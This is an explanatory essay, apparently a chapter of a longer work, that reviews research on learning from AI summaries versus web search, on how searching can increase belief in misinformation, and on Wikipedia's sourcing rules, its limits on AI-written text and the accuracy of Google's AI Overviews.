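What people read can have a similar effect on their confidence. Scharrer and colleagues found that laypeople agreed more with scientific claims, and were more confident in their own judgment, after reading articles written for the public than after reading ones written for experts. They call this the "easiness effect". Popular articles leave out much of the detail that would show how hard the question is, so readers may underestimate how much they depend on experts.

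### Web links and AI summaries

An AI summary is usually easier to read than a set of web pages, and the reader doesn't have to put the information together. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to test whether people learn less as a result, according to the abstract quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025).

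*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several studies. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote advice for the friend. In the second, 1,979 people could enter only one query, and everyone received the same information, either as linked websites or as a summary. The third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI summaries on the topic of a healthier lifestyle.

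People who read AI summaries spent less time learning than people who used web search, and said they learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these raters found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

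Adding links to the summaries made little difference. In an experiment with about 800 people, ChatGPT's answers linked to the original sources, but only about one in four people clicked on any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the research, told the magazine that people could get some of the benefits of a web search by following the links or checking the facts. The experiment suggests that most people won't do so unprompted.

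Melumad and Yun's results are good evidence that people put less effort into a subject when they read a summary. They are weaker evidence that people learn less, because the main measures were people's own reports and the advice they wrote. If searching makes people overestimate what they know, as Fisher and colleagues found, then some of the extra learning that web users reported may not be real. Original advice also isn't necessarily better, since people may give the same advice, such as planting tomatoes after the last frost, because it is correct.

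Small differences can also be statistically significant in samples this large. With 1,104 people split evenly between two groups, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations is enough.

### Experiments that found no difference

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found no difference in learning between people who used a chatbot and people who used a search engine, although they had expected to confirm that chatbot users learn less. Their 194 participants used either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after the research, and explained their own position.

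| Measure | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| How much people felt they had learned, from 1 to 5 | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time spent on research | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

The difference in time spent, shown in the last row, may help explain why the two studies disagree. Melumad and Yun's participants spent less time learning when they had summaries, whereas Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's spent 46% longer with the chatbot than with the search engine. If chatbots reduce learning mainly by letting people finish sooner, the disadvantage might disappear when people spend more time. But the chatbot users showed no measurable benefit from the extra two and a half minutes, perhaps because they spent them reading long replies.

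The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation. Going by their reported standard errors, chatbot users could have reasoned worse by about a third of a standard deviation without the experiment detecting it. A difference of that size would be consistent with Melumad and Yun's results.

The number of new arguments also doesn't show how much anyone learned. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had planned to subtract the number of arguments people listed before the research from the number they listed afterwards, but most people left out the arguments they had already given, so the researchers counted only the new ones. The study had no group that made two lists without doing research in between, so we can't tell how many of the new arguments people would have thought of anyway. Most adults also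 already have plenty to say about school uniforms.

Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, chose topics that their participants knew less about. Twenty university students, mostly studying business subjects, learned how the internet and the power grid work. They used ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other, spending up to ten minutes on each, and wrote an essay before and after each session. Two science teachers marked the essays without knowing which tool the students had used.

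The essays improved in accuracy, depth, breadth and relevance with both tools, and there was no significant overall difference between the tools. Essays written after using ChatGPT scored higher for accuracy (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6), but this was the only significant difference among seven marks. If the tools were equally good and the marks were independent, there would still be about a 30% chance of at least one such result. Students could also look at their notes while they wrote, so the essays measured how well they collected and organised information as well as what they had understood.

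Other research is closer to Melumad and Yun's view. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) found that language models reduced students' mental effort compared with search engines, but also made their scientific inquiry shallower. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged than a control group who studied in traditional ways, but scored lower on a test.

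Ten minutes with either tool can evidently teach a beginner some facts about a power grid. A lay judge also needs to recognize a wrong explanation of one, and none of these comparisons tested that directly. Divekar and colleagues describe a "knowledge paradox" that students reported in the team's earlier research. The students couldn't check a chatbot's answers without knowing the subject, and couldn't safely learn the subject from the chatbot without checking its answers. People who read several websites have the same problem, but they are more likely to notice that two sources disagree.

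## Searching to find out whether a claim is true

Reading several websites helps a lay judge notice a disagreement only if the search brings up sites that disagree. A search for a false claim may instead bring up many pages that repeat it. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that searching the web to check news articles made people more likely to believe false ones.

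### Checking the news

In the first of the team's five studies, 3,006 Americans each received three articles within 48 hours of publication. To avoid hand-picking articles, the researchers took the day's most popular one from each of five groups of websites: liberal mainstream, conservative mainstream, liberal low-quality, conservative low-quality, and low-quality with no clear politics. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to look for evidence online first.

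Articles this new were unlikely to have published fact-checks yet, so six professional fact-checkers rated them at the same time as the participants did. The fact-checkers' most common verdict counted as the correct answer.

People in the search group were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. Aslett and colleagues report this as a 19% increase, which implies a rise from about 30% to about 36%.

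In the next three studies, participants rated an article, searched, and rated it again. In the first, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article rated it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article then rejected it. In Levine and Mehrotra's study of medical vignettes, by contrast, searching changed more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

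The third study used the same articles as the second, at least three months after publication, and the fourth used new articles about COVID-19. In the fifth, participants installed a browser extension, so the researchers could confirm that people had searched and record the results Google gave them. The table shows how much searching changed the share of "true" ratings, in percentage points:

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
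|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same as study 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, with browser extension | +10.7 | +15.0 |

The headline figure is less alarming when read alongside the last column. In the two studies that compared separate groups, searching increased belief in true articles at least as much as in false ones, so people mostly became more willing to believe whatever they were checking.

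Whether that does more good than harm depends on what people look up. If believing a false article is as bad as believing a true one is good, searching does more good than harm when at least 44% of the articles are true, based on the first study's figures (5.7 / 12.9), or at least 77%, based on the second's (7.1 / 9.2). Most news that people read online is true, but they probably search more often when an article looks suspicious.

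The benefit for true articles also came mainly from those on low-quality sites, where searching increased belief by 8 to 23 points, depending on the study. When a disreputable site publishes a true story, a searcher can find other outlets reporting it. For articles from mainstream sites, the change ranged from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9, possibly because 65% to 80% of people already believed them without searching.

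### Data voids

Aslett and colleagues think that false articles gain credibility from "data voids", topics or search terms for which a search engine has little reliable material. Unreliable sites can fill these voids by copying one another's stories and repeating distinctive phrases that mainstream outlets don't use. Fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear, and most false stories never get one.

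The recorded Google results support part of this explanation. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when the article was true. The researchers classed a site as unreliable if NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, scored it below 60 out of 100.

One article in the fifth study claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable result, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered". The phrase implies that somebody planned the famine, so pages that make this claim are the most likely to contain it.

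When people pasted an article's headline or web address into Google, the search returned an unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. Some of those results were the original article, but after the researchers removed it, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with better digital skills were less likely to search this way.

Copied headlines were only part of the problem, however, because they made up only about 9% of searches. At the rates above, about 26 in every 100 searches returned an unreliable site, and only about 7 of those 26 were copied headlines. Avoiding the article's own words would therefore not affect roughly three-quarters of the searches that returned unreliable results.

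A lack of fact-checks in the first few days can't be the whole problem either, since the effect was almost as large months later.

People whose search results included a substantial share of unreliable sites believed false articles more often than people who hadn't searched. Those whose results came only from very reliable sites believed them about as often as non-searchers, so good results seem to have prevented the increase without helping people reject false articles. But as Aslett and colleagues acknowledge, the groups may have differed in other ways, because people's own search terms influenced which results they saw.

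### Objections and later tests

The instructions, given in full in *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the paper, may have contributed to the effect. Participants were asked to look for the best evidence they could find about the claim and, if no trusted source had any, to use evidence "from any source, even one you don't trust". A careful person might have taken the absence of trusted sources as a reason for doubt. However, the researchers found similar effects in an additional experiment with different wording, which weakens this objection.

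A bigger concern is the fact-checkers' verdicts, which were used to judge whether participants were right. The fact-checkers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The effect of searching was strongest for the articles they disagreed on most. When the researchers kept only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed sides, the effect pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked. Some participants who came to believe a "false" article may have had a reasonable case.

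The second, third and fourth studies also had no group that rated an article twice without searching, so some answers might have changed simply because people rated the article again. This objection doesn't apply to the first and fifth studies, which compared randomly assigned groups.

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, a companion paper from the same team, also found that searching increased belief in both false and true news. People were better at telling true news from false when they read the full article instead of just the headline and opening, and when they had information about the source. The benefit of source information fits the success of lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues told their participants to look for evidence about the claim, not about the site that published it.

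*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite result. Its 104 participants watched misleading videos about COVID-19 and rated them less credible after searching the internet, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. But they already doubted the videos before searching, so a search that only strengthened their first impression would also have lowered their ratings. Rebuttals of the videos may also have been easier to find than rebuttals of Aslett and colleagues' COVID-19 articles, which were at most three days old.

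### News claims and expert questions

Searching is probably less useful for checking news claims than for answering most expert questions. A tenant with a question about notice periods can read a statute, and a patient can read a hospital's page on gallstones, but no such reference exists for an event reported yesterday. A news article can also mislead by leaving things out, even if each statement in it is correct. Someone can look up whether food prices are rising, but finding out whether anyone planned a famine is much harder.

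In both cases, a searcher can easily find pages that agree with a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, even though the questions concerned established law and surgery. Questions about whether a treatment works fall in between. Researchers may have studied the treatment for decades, but a search can still turn up more pages from people who sell or recommend it than from people who have tested it.

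### Three ways to ask about caffeine

Search terms can tilt the results even when nobody has published anything false. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, randomly assigned people one of three Google searches about caffeine and then asked how healthy they thought it was. The middle column of the table gives examples of what pages on each topic typically cover, and the last gives participants' average rating, where 7 is the most positive:

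| Search | Typical content | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine health benefits | Alertness, athletic performance, lower rates of some diseases among coffee drinkers | 5.06 |
| Caffeine health benefits and risks | Both sides, often with a recommended daily limit | 4.43 |
| Caffeine health risks | Poor sleep, anxiety, a racing heart, advice to cut down during pregnancy | 3.51 |

A reader could check every statement on these pages, find them all correct and still get the wrong idea of the overall balance. To make sure the results caused the difference, and not the wording of the search, Leung and Urminsky gave another 251 people identical results under the three search terms. These people's ratings didn't differ by search term.

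The effect carried over to a real choice. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Another experiment found similar results with a chatbot. People read ChatGPT 3.5's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The replies acknowledged the other side, but readers' opinions on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the query.

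All these people had to use the search terms they received. When 768 people wrote their own, the wording leaned only weakly towards their existing beliefs, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24 across six topics. Most searches were neutral. For example, 25% of those about caffeine leaned one way or the other. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had chosen their search terms to confirm what they believed, so most of the bias was probably unintentional.

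One-sided search terms have a large effect on the people who use them, but search terms explain little of why people generally keep their beliefs after searching. In an experiment with 751 people, those who rated caffeine one point higher before searching with their own terms rated it 0.64 points higher afterwards. The direction of their search terms accounted for only 0.045 points of that, or about 7%. Much of the rest may be people keeping an opinion that the results gave them no strong reason to change.

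### Asking whether a treatment works

Web searches can give biased answers even to neutrally worded questions. *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (White, 2013) studied yes-or-no health questions using a survey, human ratings of search results and a search engine's logs, and compared the answers with the consensus of physicians. Searchers favoured "yes" more often than the physicians' answers justified, and the search engine usually favoured "yes" too, whether or not it was correct. About half of the answers that searchers settled on were wrong, which is no better than chance.

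White's later experiments suggest that people's existing beliefs contributed. *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* found that searching changed beliefs about such questions only slightly, and *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* found signs of confirmation bias and anchoring when people looked up medical treatments.

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, tested how much biased search results affect the accuracy of people's answers. They asked 60 university students whether each of ten treatments helps, doesn't help, or has inconclusive evidence. According to Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of clinical studies, five of the treatments help and five don't.

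Each student answered eight of the questions with a page of ten search results, which they could open, and the other two without any results. On each page, either eight results were right about the treatment and two were wrong, or the reverse. Students were right 43% of the time without results, 65% when most results were right and 23% when most were wrong. Corrected for guessing among three options, these scores are about 0.15, 0.48 and −0.15.

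Search results that were mostly wrong also nearly doubled the share of answers that were the opposite of the truth, from 20% to about 38%. These mistakes are the most dangerous because a person who makes one may be less likely to keep looking than a person who finds the evidence inconclusive.

Real search results don't lean randomly towards right or wrong answers. Earlier research by White and Hassan, which Pogacar and colleagues cite, found that about 81% of the top ten results for treatment searches said the treatment helps and only 7% said it doesn't. Averaging Pogacar and colleagues' scores for the individual treatments shows what such a lean does to accuracy:

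| | No results | Most results favour the treatment | Most results don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments that help | 48% | 73% | 37% |
| Treatments that don't help | 38% | 10% | 56% |

A search engine that favours every treatment would produce the scores in the middle column. People's average accuracy would be about 42% if half of the treatments they looked up worked. That is almost the same as without searching, because a large gain on treatments that work would roughly cancel a large loss on those that don't.

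For example, half of the students who saw no search results correctly said that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes. None of the 24 who saw mostly wrong results did, although two of their ten pages were right. Even among those who saw mostly right results, only 38% answered correctly. The students seem to have been reluctant to reject treatments in general, not just cinnamon. When they had search results for a treatment that didn't work, they chose "inconclusive" more often than "doesn't help".

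Knowing something about the treatment gave students limited protection against wrong search results. When most results were wrong, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. A correct page at the top of the list may also have helped. When most results were right, accuracy was 70% if the first result was correct and 59% if the first two were wrong, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

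The experiment probably exaggerates how easily results can mislead a determined searcher, because students couldn't change the search terms or ask for more results. For some treatments, Pogacar and colleagues had trouble finding eight pages saying the treatment didn't work, and a patient looking for them would have the same trouble. The researchers filled the gaps with pages about side effects or possible harm.

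### What reduces the effect

Leung and Urminsky tested several ways of broadening a search and found that changing the results worked without any effort from the searcher. Their search engine secretly alternated between results for a person's own search terms and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". People who used it rated caffeine at 4.72, compared with 4.22 for those who saw only results for their own terms.

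Beliefs about whether thinking abilities decline with age changed in a similar way. Ratings rose from 3.28 to 3.88 when a search engine gave balanced results, and from 3.40 to 3.98 when a chatbot was instructed to cover several viewpoints. People found the broader results just as useful and relevant as the ordinary ones. In a survey reported in Biz New Orleans' *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, 84% of users were interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though they might not remember to use it.

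These experiments measured whether people's beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate. Balanced search results are a good aim for caffeine, which has both benefits and risks. But for someone asking about cinnamon and diabetes, an equal number of pages for and against could misleadingly make the evidence look evenly divided. Pogacar and colleagues' students did best when the results favored the correct answer.

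A searcher who can't change the search engine can still use neutral terms. In the experiment with 751 people, half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", while the rest used their own terms. For people given the neutral terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.55 points afterwards, compared with 0.64 for those who used their own. The improvement was small, as one would expect when most people's own terms were already neutral.

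In an experiment with 130 people, those who did a second search of their own held on to their original beliefs at least as firmly as those who searched once.

Asking people to think about the opposite search worked better than pointing out the bias in their search terms, which Scientific American describes as having only a small effect on their final opinions. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, and first asked some of them to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. Among people who were asked this question, the benefits and risks groups' ratings ended up 0.87 points apart, about half the 1.67-point difference among those who weren't. Participants only had to imagine the opposite search, but running it would also have shown them the pages they were missing.

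## Wikipedia's verifiability policy

A person who looks up cinnamon and diabetes online has to decide which pages to believe. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have the same problem on millions of topics, often without any training in the subject. They make it more manageable by checking whether a reliable source has published a claim, rather than trying to work out for themselves whether it is true.

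Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that everything in an article comes from a reliable published source. Editors can't add a fact that nobody has published, even if they are certain of it. Quotations, and any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation to a source that directly supports them.

A reliable source is independent of its subject and has a reputation for checking facts. Academic publications are usually the best sources for science, medicine and history, but textbooks and reputable newspapers can also qualify. Personal websites and social media posts mostly don't qualify unless the writer is an established expert on the subject.

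Two other core policies address problems that citations alone don't prevent. The ban on original research stops editors from combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. The neutrality policy includes a rule on due weight, under which an article should cover each significant view roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Without this rule, an editor could cite one paper from a respectable journal to make a fringe idea seem to have as much support as the mainstream view.

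The verifiability policy once set the standard for including material as "verifiability, not truth". Social Media Today's *verifiability not truth* objects that this definition of "verifiable" contains no test of truth. The phrase meant that editors couldn't include a claim just because they believed it, but it was easy to read as permission to add a published falsehood. The policy now mentions the old wording only in a note, and editors can agree to leave out verifiable material that doesn't improve an article. Wikipedia's essay *Verifiability, and truth*, which gives some editors' opinion and isn't a rule, argues that content must also match the known facts.

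### From an edit to a citation

Suppose an editor adds to the article on simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, that grapefruit juice raises the level of the drug in the blood. This is true, but the editor gives no source. A second editor who knows no pharmacology can delete the sentence or mark it "citation needed" without showing that the claim is wrong, because whoever adds or restores material must supply the source.

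The first editor cites a newspaper's health column. A third editor objects that newspapers are not reliable sources for medical claims, so the first editor replaces the column with a review article from a pharmacology journal. Anyone who now wants to remove the sentence has to name a specific problem, such as a source that doesn't support it.

Later, someone changes "simvastatin" to "statins", the family of drugs it belongs to, and leaves the footnote unchanged. But grapefruit juice has little effect on pravastatin, another statin. An editor who opens the review article can see that the new sentence is too broad and mark it "failed verification".

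Another editor finds one paper showing that grapefruit juice raises simvastatin levels and a second showing that high levels can damage muscle. The editor writes that grapefruit juice can cause muscle damage in people who take the drug. The inference is sensible, but the editor needs a source for the conclusion itself because Wikipedia bans original research.

These editors had to know that a review article is a better source than a health column, and to notice that a statement about one drug doesn't apply to every drug in its family. They could do both without knowing that grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down simvastatin.

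Editors can ask about a particular source on a public noticeboard, and since 2018 they have kept a list of ratings for sources that come up often. But they still have to decide which experts to trust, as lay judges do outside Wikipedia. Due weight is probably the hardest rule for a layperson to apply, because it requires knowing the views across a whole field and not just the claims in one paper.

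Reporting what a source says is also easier than applying it to a case, which is where Chevalier and Dosso's computer science students mostly failed. A Wikipedia editor only has to report a drug's benefits and risks, leaving patients who read the article to work out what these mean for them.

### The rule for medical articles

Wikipedia has a separate, stricter guideline on medical sources. Editors should base claims about health on review articles, medical textbooks, and guidance from major health organisations. They should generally avoid relying on a single trial, laboratory research, or news reports.

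For example, an editor might find a small trial in a peer-reviewed journal in which cinnamon lowered blood sugar. The trial would count as a reliable source for many purposes, but deciding whether it outweighs other trials with different results takes training in medicine and statistics. A systematic review, which collects and assesses all the relevant studies, already includes that judgment, so the editor can report its conclusion.

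The disadvantage is that an important new result may have to wait until someone writes a review that includes it, and some rare diseases have few reviews.

### Accuracy compared with expert works

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy is more than 20 years old. For a news article in *Nature*, Giles (2005) had experts compare Wikipedia's entries on scientific topics with those in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs of articles, the experts found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors.

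Wikipedia had 32% more problems than *Britannica*, though people often summarise this result as showing that the two were about equally accurate. *Britannica* disputed the comparison, arguing that many of the supposed errors weren't errors, but *Nature* stood by its findings. The test was also done when Wikipedia was much younger.

Later results depend on the field and on how researchers check the articles. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014) compared Wikipedia's information on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete. Hasty and colleagues (2014) checked articles on ten costly medical conditions against peer-reviewed research and reported errors in nine of them. Textbook facts about common drugs are fairly settled, but a reviewer can often find a paper that disagrees with a statement about treating back pain. A commentary excerpted in Briefly's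 *The academic community failed Wikipedia for 25 years* describes Wikipedia's health and psychology articles as often reasonable alternatives to professional sources.

The missing 16% in the drug study may be a bigger problem for a lay judge than the errors, because someone who reads a correct but incomplete list of a drug's interactions cannot tell that one is missing.

### Whether the sources support the text

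An article can be accurate even if its citations are poor, so researchers have also checked the citations. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,485 biographies. It used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to split sentences into small factual claims and judge whether the cited sources supported each one. About 27% of the claims checked in the main text had no support in the publicly accessible sources cited for them.

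They also compared each article's introduction with the rest of the article, which is supposed to cover everything important in the introduction. About 19% of the claims in the introductions had no support in the rest of the article. Many of these were dates and places of birth or death, which a reader can often look up elsewhere.

Many Wikipedia articles rely on books and paywalled papers, which Walden and colleagues couldn't check. Editors also sometimes put one citation at the start or end of a paragraph to cover all of it, so the source for a claim may be attached to a different sentence. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of Wikipedia is wrong, or even unsourced.

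The judgments are uncertain. When pairs of researchers independently rated 160 claims, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.54. Adding the model's ratings raised this slightly. Some of the disagreement may arise because the evidence is spread out. When a claim depended on more than one sentence in a source, those sentences were on average almost nine sentences apart. An editor who looks for a single matching sentence could wrongly conclude that the source doesn't support the claim.

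Few readers make this check. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how people used the references on English Wikipedia over four weeks in 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). On desktops, they held the mouse over a footnote long enough to see the reference in about 1.4% of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses cited, 93% received no clicks during that period.

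Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly open a source when Wikipedia doesn't have the information they want, so some of these clicks weren't attempts to check a claim. Readers used references more on short articles (0.68% of views) than on long ones (0.27%), and more on low-quality articles than on high-quality ones of similar length.

A few people who check sources can still catch errors for everyone else. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, puts the month's total at more than 14 million clicks. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded editors, the people most likely to be checking, from their data. But about 83% of articles had fewer than 300 views in the four weeks, so on most of them no more than a couple of readers would have opened any source. A false citation in an obscure article could last a long time.

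### Wrong sources and overruled experts

A claim can pass every check and still be false because its source is wrong. According to a popular story, spinach got its reputation as a rich source of iron because a nineteenth-century chemist misplaced a decimal point. *Academic urban legends* (Rekdal, 2014), which the verifiability policy cites, traces how academics repeated this story without good evidence for it. Wikipedia editors could have cited respectable journals for the story while following all the rules.

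Wikipedia's "Verifiable but not false" page suggests comparing several sources, since a statement that many of them contradict is probably false. It also says that people educated in a topic are better at spotting false text. Comparing sources doesn't help when they have all copied the same mistake, as in the spinach story. They may have copied it from Wikipedia itself. Editors aren't allowed to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia, but this is hard to check because newspapers seldom mention where they found a detail such as a date.

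Conversely, an expert can be right and still be overruled. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse had studied the trial that followed the 1886 Haymarket bombing in Chicago. He tried to correct a statement in Wikipedia that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants with the bombing. The trial records contained the testimony of more than a hundred witnesses. He wrote in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in 2012 that other editors had reversed his changes, partly because most published histories disagreed with him.

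This was a failure, but giving experts the final say would cause other problems. Editors usually can't confirm who someone is, and a person with a doctorate may be defending a theory that the rest of the field rejects. A lay editor can't tell that person from Messer-Kruse by following their arguments. An expert with new evidence can publish it and cite the publication, though Wikipedia's due-weight rule may limit the space it gets until other experts accept it. So Wikipedia will usually be slow to correct a field's accepted view when that view is wrong.

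Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, made a broader complaint in 2021 that the site mainly reflects the establishment's point of view (*Can we cite Wikipedia?*, 2025). This follows partly from Wikipedia's policies, which tie articles to mainstream sources. That helps someone looking up a drug's side effects, but it is more of a concern in politics, where the choice of which newspapers count as reliable can settle much of what an article says. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* replies to critics in general that no source is completely reliable, so the useful comparison is between Wikipedia and the alternatives.

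### Text written by AI

English Wikipedia's editors have restricted AI-written text in several steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators can quickly delete articles that show certain signs of unreviewed AI writing |
| 24 November 2025 | Editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch |
| 20 March 2026 | Editors may not use language models to write or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions |
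| 24 September 2026 | The editing software warns people who paste in text that carries traces of a major chatbot |

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions to its ban. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content and they review the changes. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages under separate rules. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* reports that some AI translations swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian edition adopted a similar ban in May 2026.

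According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), more than 40 editors discussed the March rule and most strongly supported it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, was worried about AI agents that can edit around the clock. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

The best evidence on the citations in AI-written articles comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and other newcomers to edit Wikipedia. It ran 3,078 new articles by its participants through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and published the results in January 2026 in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. Pangram flagged 178 of the articles (5.8%), all written after ChatGPT's launch. About half of the organisation's staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles.

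Wiki Education expected to find invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Wiki Education doesn't report similarly checking the articles that Pangram didn't flag, so we can't tell how much worse the flagged ones were. Walden and colleagues' 27% isn't a fair comparison, since it is based on individual claims in biographies. Still, one would expect careless human writers to make this error in far fewer sentences.

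A real source that doesn't support the text is much harder to catch than an invented one, because somebody has to obtain and read it, while a search for an invented title often finds nothing. The verifiability policy works best when people have read the sources they cite, which used to be a fairly safe assumption about anyone who could write a coherent, well-referenced paragraph. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the organization's technology chief, Sage Ross, explains that editors relied on coherent writing to judge how far to trust a contributor. A chatbot can now produce such a paragraph in seconds, but checking it may take an hour.

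Editors have responded by making contributors do more of the checking. Normally, someone who removes a sourced statement must name a specific problem with it. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors can remove a contributor's likely AI-written edits without reviewing them, for example if the contributor is blocked for using AI. Anyone who restores the text must first check all of it against its sources. Wiki Education has a similar rule for its participants. If Pangram flags their text, they must quote the passage that supports each claim before the text can return (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*, 2026).

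Ross said in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to link a particular claim to a particular source. They may be more useful for checking citations than for writing them. In Walden and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o-mini, already an old model, was about as consistent as people in judging whether sources supported claims. Wiki Education is looking for a way to automate such checks across Wikipedia, though paywalled papers and printed books would remain difficult to check.

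## AI summaries and AI-written pages in search results

Wikipedia's editors have largely banned AI-written text, but since 2024 Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary links for many searches. More than 2 billion people see these summaries each month. People see them without asking for them, whereas they choose to open a chatbot.

People who type whole questions into Google see AI summaries most often. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for about 10% of non-question searches, 65% of questions, and 84% of questions beginning with "how".

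### How Google makes a summary and where it can fail

Google first retrieves pages related to the search. A version of its language model, Gemini, then writes an answer from them, with links to pages that are meant to support it. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article, gives examples of failures at each step.

The pages themselves may be wrong. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, made up a hot-dog-eating championship and published a blog post naming himself the winner. A day later, he searched for the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs, and Google's summary put him first. A Google spokesperson replied that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That is a fair description of Germain's search, but serious topics have data voids too.

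The model can also misread a good page. When someone asked which year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the organisation's own list of members, which includes him, but the summary stated that there was no record of his induction.

Finally, the pages an AI summary links to may not support its text. Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1986, but one summary gave the year as 1987 and linked to three pages. A Facebook page didn't give the opening date, a travel blog gave only a vague one, and a Wikipedia article gave both years. A reader who opened all three still wouldn't have known which year was right.

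A lay judge can catch mistakes in how an AI summary describes a page by opening the link. If the page itself is wrong, the summary will match it, so the judge needs a source whose information comes from elsewhere.

### Tests with short factual questions

The article's accuracy figures come from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check other models' claims. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual test written by OpenAI. Google's AI summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

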